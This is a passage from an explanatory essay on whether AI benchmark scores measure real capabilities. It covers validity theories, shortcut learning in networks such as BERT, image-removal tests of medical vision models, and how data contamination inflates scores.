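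The argument fails if the model has memorised the test bugs, because they are no longer independent of a model that trained on them. Zheng, Lin and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of one SWE-bench task, reproduced the task's text and the official fix. If the imaginary model recalled 350 fixes and worked out 120 of the other 150, its expected score on new bugs would be nearer 80% than 94%, assuming that the bugs it recalled were no harder than the rest.

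A shortcut can leave the expected score correct but break the inference from that score to bug-fixing. Suppose the hidden tests try only the example given in the bug report. A model could add a line that returns the right output for that example without fixing the bug. If tests for other bugs in these projects have the same weakness, the model will still score about 94% on them, but passing will no longer mean that the bug is fixed.

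Answer retrieval breaks the same inference. The benchmark consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed, so a model that finds the published fixes online could do equally well on other old bugs from the same source, but looking for a published fix would not help it with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Brute-force search may cause no problem until the company tries to use the model. If the model writes 200 fixes and keeps one that passes the project's own thorough tests, the bug is probably gone. But the company's software may have few tests, or the company may not want to pay for 200 attempts. If the evaluators used the hidden tests to choose among the 200 fixes, the score itself is already a problem, because the 94% depends on their selection as well as on the model.

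The last inference can fail even when a model takes the intended route throughout. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees.

### Borsboom's causes

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a much shorter definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. Correlation isn't enough, so a scale doesn't measure height even though tall people tend to be heavy.

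By this definition, the quadratics test doesn't measure algebra in the program, because no skill in algebra helped to produce the 100%. That would be true even if the program did well on every other algebra test by using a separate trick for each. Borsboom's verdict on the wrong route is therefore the strictest of the four. It is also the hardest to reach, because a tester has to know what caused the answers. In a case such as System B, the program that has stored every sum of two two-digit numbers, the tester would first need a theory of what the ability to add consists of.

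### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben's main objection to Borsboom's account is that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. He considers three replies:

- Researchers might find the attribute by examining the model's internal workings. So far, he says, they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the location of Paris.
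- Defenders of the account might accept that benchmarks measure no capabilities in models at all. He finds this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.
- They might identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another, so only correlations would be left, and the account would turn into Cronbach and Meehl's.

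Freiesleben groups Messick with Kane and objects that they explain how to justify conclusions from a score but say little about what the construct is. Messick also made the consequences of using a test part of its validity, which Freiesleben thinks makes the concept too broad. Kane accepted that constructs such as reasoning usually need a nomological network to support them, and Freiesleben allows that the accounts can work together.

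His own procedure starts with the network. For reasoning, he borrows one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a score for each capability, and compare the scores across many models. Reasoning scores should correlate with working memory scores and, in his example, be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If the results disagree with the theory, either the theory or the benchmarks could be wrong, but he would usually suspect the benchmarks first because AI researchers are still learning how to design them.

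This gives "reasoning" a definite meaning, close to what people mean when they apply the word to each other. His objection to Borsboom is less convincing when the question is whether a model took a wrong route, because a tester can show that something other than reasoning caused a score without proving that reasoning exists inside the model. Pfungst, for example, found out what made the horse Clever Hans stop tapping without a theory of how a horse would do arithmetic.

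### A shortcut that preserves the correlations

Borsboom and his colleagues wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a real cause will produce correlations, so the right pattern is at least a necessary condition. Even if there is no such cause, the pattern gives some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. But a wrong route can produce the same pattern, and such routes are easy to construct.

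Suppose a share t of a benchmark's items is within a model's real ability, and a shortcut gives every model the right answer to half of the items it would otherwise miss. The model's score is then

s = t + 0.5(1 − t) = 0.5 + 0.5t

Models whose real ability is 20%, 40% and 60% will score 60%, 70% and 80%. Because the scores rise linearly with real ability, they correlate with any other test exactly as real ability does. The benchmark would therefore pass every correlational check in Freiesleben's procedure, even though the weakest model's score is three times its real ability.

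A shortcut is easier to detect with the network when only some models take it. If one model in fifty scores 90% on algebra and 10% on all related tests, it will stand out on a graph even if it hardly changes the overall correlation.

Wrong routes may be hard to detect from correlations between tests, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard and found that every pair correlated positively, with an average of 0.79. The main factor behind the scores closely followed models' release dates. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capability" identified by the usual statistical analyses is often little more than a stand-in for model size. Larger models also tend to memorise more, so a benchmark that rewarded only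 memory might still correlate well with tests of reasoning. A prediction that two capabilities are unrelated could also fail even if both tests were sound.

Kearns's remedy is a statistical model that treats size as a separate influence on capabilities. It predicted results on new benchmarks better than an existing method did. The conclusion can still depend on the analysis. Zhu asked whether four benchmarks of paid work measure something that the other benchmarks don't. A standard test of the correlations found only one factor, so it found nothing distinct about the work benchmarks. But three factors predicted a model's scores on those benchmarks better than one did, at least with the most accurate prediction methods.

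A network can include more than correlations, however. Cronbach and Meehl's list of evidence included studies of how scores change between occasions and of how people arrive at their answers. A theory of algebra also predicts that someone who can solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0 can solve x² − 7x + 10 = 0, and that a model scoring 80% on one test will score about 80% on an equally hard one. Testing these predictions would immediately expose the shortcut. If a wrong route satisfied every such prediction too, Cronbach and Meehl would have no grounds for calling it wrong, but Borsboom still might.

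### Coaching and score inflation

Schools provide decades of evidence that test scores can rise without a matching improvement in the skill being tested. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, compares a test to an opinion poll. Pollsters question a thousand voters to learn about millions, and a campaign that won over only those thousand would do very well in the poll and lose the election. Similarly, a teacher who concentrates on the forty questions likely to be on a test can raise students' scores without improving their knowledge of the rest of the subject.

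In 1991 Koretz and his colleagues reported on a large American school district that had replaced one commercial mathematics test with another. Third-graders' results fell by about half a school year in the first year of the new test, then climbed back to roughly the old level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of current students. These students scored about half a school year below earlier students, whose teachers had been preparing them for that test, so the children had become better at whichever test the district was using.

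Kentucky had a similar experience in the 1990s, when its gains on the state mathematics test were about four times as large as its gains on a national one. Students had little reason to prepare for the national test because its results had no consequences.

Some preparation, such as more teaching time or better lessons, raises real skill, and those gains show up on other tests too. Koretz reserves the word "coaching" for preparation that focuses on small details of a particular test. He criticises a preparation book that told students to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 on the grounds that right triangles in exam questions often have sides in those proportions. A student who memorises the ratios without understanding Pythagoras's theorem can answer those questions, but will be stuck on a triangle whose short sides are 2 and 3.

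This kind of inflation doesn't necessarily change the correlations between tests. If every school coaches about equally, the strongest students still score highest, but all the scores are too high. Koretz's method detects this inflation by comparing the size of the gains on two tests, which correlations don't measure.

Schmon's *Measuring the Ruler* similarly argues that an AI benchmark supports a conclusion about a capability only for the kind of system on which someone has validated it, and that the same score can mean different things for two models if developers optimised them differently. A test that worked well on last year's models may need checking again after developers have spent a year trying to improve scores on it.

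### Do rankings survive when scores fall?

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Paul separates two conclusions people draw from a leaderboard. Paul says that concluding model A is better than model B requires only a reliable test, while concluding that A has some capability requires evidence from beyond the benchmark. Paul predicts that rewording the questions will leave the ranking unchanged, but changing their structure will make the scores collapse.

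Paul reports that rankings held up across 264,761 paraphrased questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure, so the data are probably the same. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and gave them to 34 models. Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 28 of the 34 scored lower and only one scored higher. But on each benchmark the agreement between the old and new rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was above 0.9. A τ of 0.9 means that about 28 of the 561 pairs of models changed order.

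That stability is less impressive because the models were so far apart, with average scores ranging from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%. A drop of a few points can't do much to reorder them. Rankings seem less stable elsewhere. *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, a 2026 paper on rewording, reports that small changes that preserved the meaning altered rankings significantly, and that replacing words did more harm than rearranging sentences. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the models took the intended route, since a model may recognise a memorised question even when it is reworded.

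To examine changes of structure, Paul compares benchmarks with their successors. Scores fell from 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to 0.37% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. They fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a later coding benchmark with faults of its own, and the ranking stayed the same.

These falls don't by themselves show that the earlier scores came from a wrong route, because a harder test lowers scores even for someone who takes the intended route. A student can get 94% in algebra and 78% in calculus without having cheated at algebra. Designers usually make a successor because the old benchmark has become too easy, so Paul's prediction of a collapse would often come true whatever route the models had taken.

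People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, so ordinary difficulty doesn't explain the fall in scores. But the two ARC figures may not come from the same model, and they measure different things, since ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency and gives no worked examples. In the recordings, ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 had identified the mirror effect central to one game but kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. This looks like difficulty with an unfamiliar kind of task, and it is little evidence of how models had solved the older puzzles. The fall was also temporary, since the best models were scoring close to 100% by autumn.

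The coding figures are closer to a fair comparison, but they leave the same doubt. If experienced programmers took both benchmarks and their success rate also fell by 16 points, greater difficulty would be enough to explain the models' fall. If the programmers' rate fell by only two points, there would be good reason to suspect contamination or a shortcut on the older benchmark. Koretz largely avoided this problem because publishers had given the school tests to national samples of students, so he could compare each result with the norm for that test.

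Paul's other result avoids the problem because it compares two models with the same score. Both scored 100%, but one was about forty times as sensitive to paraphrases as the other. Their scores give no evidence that the original test was harder for either model, yet the two would not be equally dependable for users who phrase things their own way.

### What benchmark designers check

Few designers collect the evidence that these comparisons need. Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and used keywords and a language model to cut the number to 522. A team of 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each one.

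| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

About two thirds of the papers lack the comparison with similar tests that Cronbach and Meehl would look for first, and about as many lack the human results that would help to distinguish difficulty from a wrong route. When papers do define the construct, nearly half of the definitions are contested. These counts are somewhat rough because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

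Bean and colleagues write that for many constructs the process behind an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. They recommend that designers check for contamination and keep some questions private. They also suggest that, where the meaning of a term such as "reasoning" is disputed, designers say what it excludes, such as repeating a memorised answer. A designer who states these exclusions before testing any models has specified what the easiness has to be irrelevant to, which Messick's account leaves open.

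## Do systems that score well by shortcuts lack the skill?

A benchmark designer can say in advance that a memorised answer won't count as reasoning. Excluding a shortcut is harder, because the designer may not know that the test contains one. Neural networks often learn rules that surprise the people who trained them.

### Why networks learn shortcuts

To train a classifier, a developer gives it labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce its errors. Any rule that predicts the labels will reduce the errors, including rules the developer did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white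 pixels (the moons were smaller), and it used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer predicted the label.

Nothing in the training pictures showed which rule people wanted. Developers usually test a network on examples they kept out of training, but if they split one collection at random, both parts contain the same pattern. To tell which rule the network learned, they need test examples on which the rules give different answers.

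The rule a network learns depends partly on which rule is easiest for it to learn. Geirhos and colleagues cite research showing that the standard training method favours simple functions, and that the usual measure of error tends to stop a network learning more once it has one simple predictor. Which functions are simple depends on the network's design. This network could easily learn to use position, but a common type of image network couldn't have, because it treats all positions alike.

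The same thing happens with real data. One network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. Animals also use shortcuts, as Clever Hans did. Some laboratory rats surprised researchers by seeming to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls, until someone found that they were smelling the paint.

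### Three shortcuts in reading

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen predicted which shortcuts language models would learn and then built a test on which those shortcuts fail. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not.

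A model could get the first pair right just by noticing that the second sentence reuses words from the first. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it:

- **Shared words:** the first sentence implies any sentence made from its words.
- **Unbroken run:** the first sentence implies any run of consecutive words in it. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which doesn't imply "The actor danced".
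- **Complete clause:** the first sentence implies any complete clause it contains. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply "The artist slept".

The training data made these shortcuts likely. MNLI, the standard training set for the task, has about 393,000 sentence pairs, of which 2,158 support the shared-words rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negative such as "don't" in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with another shortcut, treating a negative that is missing from the second sentence as a sign of contradiction.

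For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They filled each template in 1,000 ways, which made 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't succeed by knowing, for example, that students read books and not the reverse.

BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. The table shows its results on the new pairs, where random guessing would score 50%.

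| Shortcut | Where the shortcut is right | Where it is wrong | Where it is wrong, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 95% | 16% | 100% |
| Unbroken run | 99% | 4% | 100% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% | 100% |

A score of 4% is much worse than guessing, which suggests BERT was following a rule that gives the wrong answer on these pairs. Online workers also did worse on the new pairs, getting 76% right compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But their accuracy was about the same whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so these shortcuts probably didn't cause their mistakes.

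The last column shows BERT's results after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training set, which made the set about 8% larger. BERT now got every kind of pair right, and its score on MNLI stayed at 84%.

BERT might have learned only the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the extra training. BERT had originally got 8% right on pairs like "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. After extra training without any such pairs, it got 84%. But before the extra training, it had also correctly judged that the first sentence implies the second in every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". When the extra training left out these pairs but kept passive sentences that didn't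 imply the second sentence, BERT got every one of these pairs wrong. It had probably replaced one shortcut with another, that passive sentences never imply the second sentence.

BERT had part of the skill before the extra training, though its 84% on MNLI was a poor guide to how much. It couldn't do the task across the ordinary range of cases, but other researchers had found that it could match verbs with their subjects, which usually requires identifying the subject. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT had the information needed to tell who paid whom, but hadn't learned from MNLI to use it. BERT's success on some withheld templates supports this view. The extra training also helped on another set of sentences, which compared things like cats and dogs. In cases where the shared-words rule fails, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for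 long ones.

### Answering without the picture

McCoy and colleagues had to guess the shortcuts before they could test for them. Partial-input tests avoid the guessing by removing something the task is supposed to require and checking whether the system still succeeds. A tester can remove the passage from a reading test, the first sentence from a pair like those above, or the image from a question about an image. They can even remove the question, leaving only the possible answers.

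A system's score without the image has to be compared with what it could get without any information about the particular item, which is often more than random guessing would get. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that over half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, are "2", so a program that always answers "2" would get most of them right. If a system without the image does better than the best fixed answer, the remaining text must contain clues.

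Medical benchmarks often contain such clues. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on published clinical cases with the images removed. Its score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on cases from *JAMA*. A doctor might also make some of these diagnoses from the written history alone.

A more revealing test withheld the images from 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. Random guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7%. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20%, so the original set of options had been helping it, perhaps because it had seen the questions before. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is what a patient would want.

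In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no images. They also trained a small language model on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without ever processing an image, it beat every leading model they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This is very strong evidence that the benchmark's questions give away their answers.

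The 70–80% figure is less informative because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 70% on it with images and guesses without them will get about 50%, which is 71% of its accuracy with images, even if the text contains no clues.

Scores on some tests depend much more on the images. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of real online medical consultations in China, adding patients' photographs raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, nearly doubling some of them.

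### Success without an image doesn't prove blindness

If someone asks what colour the bananas in a photograph are but forgets to attach it, "yellow" is a good guess. Someone who guesses yellow may still say "green" when shown a photograph of green bananas. Likewise, a model's success without the image shows that the question is a flawed test of vision, but it doesn't show what the model does when it has the image. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and *Mirage Probes* (2026), which studies the same behaviour, notes that an output alone can't reveal whether a model ignored an image it was given.

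Some of the data from Asadi and colleagues suggest that models often use images. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. A model that repeated the answers it gave without the image would score zero on the rest. But on the remaining questions from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. They could hardly have scored this high without getting a lot from the images. On a benchmark of microscope images, however, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% after the same filtering, which is about what guessing would give.

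A better test is to keep the question and change the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received only the text scored 55.3%. Always answering "no" would have scored only slightly less, at 52.0%, but the text-only model still beat two of the five models that received both text and images.

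Lotfinia and colleagues then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. In one version the right answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. If a model uses the image to answer the question, its answers should change more often in the second version. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything, so it was ignoring the images. Another changed its answers about equally often in both versions.

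Qwen3-VL-32B used the X-rays, though not very well. It changed 48% of its correct answers when swapping the X-ray reversed the right answer, compared with 26% when the swap left the right answer unchanged. Only removing the image can be misleading, because the model kept 64% of its correct answers without an X-ray and so seemed hardly to use them. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

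Gu and colleagues did a similar test on 40 questions, replacing each image with one that matched an originally wrong option. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as evidence that models rely on learned associations between images and answers. But the result also suggests that GPT-5 used the images at least some of the time. The questions and options stayed the same, so a model that ignored the images would have kept giving its old answers and scored close to zero, whereas GPT-5 switched to the new right answer about half the time. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

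### Grading the rule as well as the answer

Removing or swapping an input can show that a model used it, but not what the model did with it. In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues judged whether each rule that a solver stated fitted the worked examples and, if so, whether it was the rule the designers intended. When four of them classified the same 192 rules separately, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

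The table covers only grids that were right. The models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

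About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people, or 9% if the unclear rules are left out. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they saw a number for each colour while people saw coloured pictures. People might also rely on patterns in the numbers if they saw them.

An unintended rule can still be a good one. In one puzzle, the task was to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Covered shapes tend to have parts missing, and the rule worked on every test grid for that puzzle. It would fail on a stack where another shape filled a smaller share of its rectangle than the bottom shape did.

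The published percentages imply that o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. For Gemini the figures are 95% and 54%. Some of this difference may arise because harder puzzles cause both unintended rules and mistakes. But we would also expect such a difference if the unintended rules were mostly shortcuts. A test with only one grid per puzzle gives full credit when such a rule happens to produce the right grid.

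In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the freely available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Occasional mistakes in applying the right rule can't easily explain this gap. A model that always found the right rule but made a mistake on 14% of grids would complete all ten about 22% of the time, but it would get 86% of grids right overall, whereas Qwen got 63%.

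They also trained a small network from scratch on the three worked examples for each puzzle, and it fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples for each, it fully solved 58%. As with BERT, many of the failures seem to have happened because the training examples fit too many possible rules.

Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When the puzzles were images, o3 with Python stated the intended rule on 40.0% of them but produced the right grid on 29.2%. Gemini stated it on 23.5% and produced the right grid on 5.8%. Even when the puzzles were text, Claude's score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when Beger and colleagues accepted right answers in the wrong format.

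One odd rule doesn't show that a model always solves puzzles that way, either. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test items three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the items. In another experiment, they replaced the usual numbers with symbols such as "?" and "&", and GPT-5.2's score on the original ARC puzzles fell from about 79% to 65%. The model evidently relied on the numbers to some extent, but most of its success didn't depend on them.

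### Real patterns that people don't use

A shortcut may use real information about the thing being classified. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT studied image changes that are too small for people to notice but make a network misclassify the image, for example by mistaking a dog for a cat. They altered many images this way, labelled each with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on them. Nearly every label would look wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in a photograph, even though people don't use it.

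The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that such patterns may be like artefacts in other sciences, which arise from the way an instrument interacts with what it measures. An artefact can mislead scientists until they understand it, and then it can be useful. On this view, dismissing a pattern just because people can't see it would be a form of mechanistic chauvinism, the mistake of treating the human method as the only real one.

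People also use shortcuts. For example, they recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. BERT's unbroken-run rule produces the same mistake. Nobody concludes that these people can't read English, because they usually notice when a sentence doesn't mean what the shortcut suggests.

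However, Ilyas and colleagues showed only that the invisible patterns predict labels in ordinary photographs. A real pattern may not hold everywhere people want to use the system, and an attacker can reverse these ones with a change nobody would notice. A network that relies on them may therefore be very good at sorting holiday photographs but unsafe for checking identities.

### Is the regularity in the test or in the world?

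A shortcut can rely on a regularity that the test's makers did not create. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them is using a real pattern, since cows do stand on grass most of the time, but it still fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The "2" in VSI-Bench is different. There is no general reason for things to come in pairs, so it seems natural to call that regularity part of the test, put there by its makers.

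So it is more useful to ask whether a regularity holds in all the cases the claim covers than to ask where it came from. Relying on grass may be good enough for counting cows in photographs of one farm's fields, but not for recognising cows in general. The metal token helped predict pneumonia in the hospitals where the network trained, but it was useless in others.

Even a regularity that holds almost everywhere can be disputed as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer fairly well without the video because most refrigerators are about the same height. They count this as a shortcut because the benchmark is supposed to measure visual understanding. They are right if the claim is that the model can measure things by looking at them. But if the claim is only that it can estimate the sizes of things in a kitchen, knowing how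 tall refrigerators usually are is part of the skill, and a person would use the same knowledge.

Brown and colleagues measure how much a model could learn from a test's own patterns. They train a language model on the text of four fifths of the test, including the answers, then test it on the remaining fifth without images. They repeat this until they have covered every question. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench but made almost no difference on MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was made. GPT-4o could still answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, probably by relying on general knowledge, since the test had few patterns of its own to learn.

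The method can't fully separate patterns specific to the test from facts about the world, because a model can learn both from test answers. In VSI-Bench, the average size of each kind of object is an excellent clue to the size of another object of that kind, and dishwashers are about the same size outside the benchmark too. The surest check is to collect new cases from wherever people intend to use the system. In one part of the chest X-ray test, every question asks about a finding that radiologists had marked in the image, so answering "yes" every time scores 100%. In a clinic, the same strategy would give wrong answers for healthy patients.

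## When is having seen the answers cheating, and when is it learning?

New cases also guard against the simpler possibility that the model trained on the old ones. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes most benchmarks, often with their answers. Whether or not the developer intended it, a model's training can resemble studying from old exam papers or cheating by getting the exam paper the night before.

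### Degrees of exposure

One of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, is a report that Django, a popular tool for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break. A model's training data could contain any of these:

- the report together with the programmers' fix
- the report alone
- a blog post that describes the bug in other words
- a later version of Django's code, which includes the corrected line but doesn't mention the bug
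- thousands of bug reports and fixes from other projects

A model that trained on the bug report and its fix can repeat the fix, while one that trained on thousands of other fixes has had the kind of practice programmers get at work. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a model that remembers much of Django's code. Someone who has maintained Django for years remembers much of it too, and an employer would call that experience. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, notes that different kinds of exposure raise scores through different mechanisms and by different amounts.

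Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark on purpose without using the test itself, by writing similar items or tuning the model to the answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing". It is much like the coaching that inflates school test scores.

### How much exposure adds to a score

Suppose a model has seen a share c of a benchmark's items. It gets a share m of the seen items right and a share g of the unseen ones. Its score is then

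s = c·m + (1 − c)·g

If a model has seen 30% of the items, and gets 95% of those and 60% of the others right, it scores 0.285 + 0.42 = 70.5%. On a test it had never seen, it would score 60%. The inflation is c(m − g), where c is the share of items seen, m is the accuracy on those items and g is the accuracy on the rest. Here that is 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 points.

Readers know only the score, s. If the same model had seen half the items, a score of 70.5% would mean it got only 46% of the unseen ones right. So a developer who admits to "some contamination" without estimating how much has told readers very little about how well the model does on unseen items.

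In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured m and g by deliberately contaminating models. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, kept 10,000 of them out of the training data, and inserted others at random points, up to 144 times each. The table shows the accuracy of their smallest and largest models. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

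| Size of model | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

If 30% of a test consisted of questions that the larger model had seen 12 times, it would score 61% instead of 52%.

Bordt and colleagues assigned questions so that the two groups were equally hard. On a real benchmark, the questions that circulate most widely may also be the easiest, because they concern things that many web pages explain, so the model might have done better on them anyway. If h is the accuracy it would have had on the seen items without seeing them, the inflation is c(m − h). With h at 75%, this is 6 points rather than 10.5. In that case, comparing the model's results on seen and unseen items would exaggerate what it gained from exposure.

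The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted a multiple-choice question as memorised if a model could write out its answer options exactly when given the question. By this measure, three small models from 2023 had memorised about 7% of MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and they were on average 47% less accurate on those questions than on the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that models learn some things by rote without understanding them.

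The models may simply have been able to write out the answer options for questions they had never seen. Nearly 900 of MMLU's 14,000 questions ask whether two actions are morally wrong, and all of these have the same four options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong". The models were also given five solved examples, from which they could have picked up the options. Small models do badly on these questions, which could account for the low accuracy.

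### Searching for the text

The obvious way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020. But most developers keep their training data secret, and *Excess Separability* cites evidence that a paraphrased test item can go undetected by such a search and still raise the score.

Outsiders can search the web for benchmark questions instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked up 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% whose search results contained both the right answer and much of the question's wording. A flag shows that the question was available online, but not that any particular model trained on it.

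They then hid either a wrong option or one word of each question and asked six models to fill it in. This method flagged 72.5% of the same questions. Reddy and Karmakar treat that as strong evidence of memorisation, because they put the chance of guessing a hidden word at about 1 in 50,000. But that figure assumes the word is picked at random. Anyone who knows a little physics can complete "the speed of light in a ___", and language models are extremely good at this. The 72.5% therefore mixes memory of the test with ordinary knowledge, and the method doesn't separate them.

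The wording of a wrong option is harder to work out. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same test but also hides options in newly written questions, as a baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reconstructed far fewer options there than on existing benchmarks. They still got a few right, probably because options can follow a pattern, such as 10, 20, 30 and 40. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence of memory.

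Another method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. The questions could have come in any order, so a model that hasn't trained on the file should show no such difference. If a model does, researchers can calculate how unlikely the difference would be by chance. *Excess Separability* points out that this method detects only training on the file as a whole, and misses questions that appeared in the training data one at a time or reworded.

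### Asking a model to finish the question

Someone who hears the first half of a long question and recites the second half has almost certainly seen it before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models this way on the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. One problem asks for how many integers n > 1 the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem word for word and then gave the right answer, 7.

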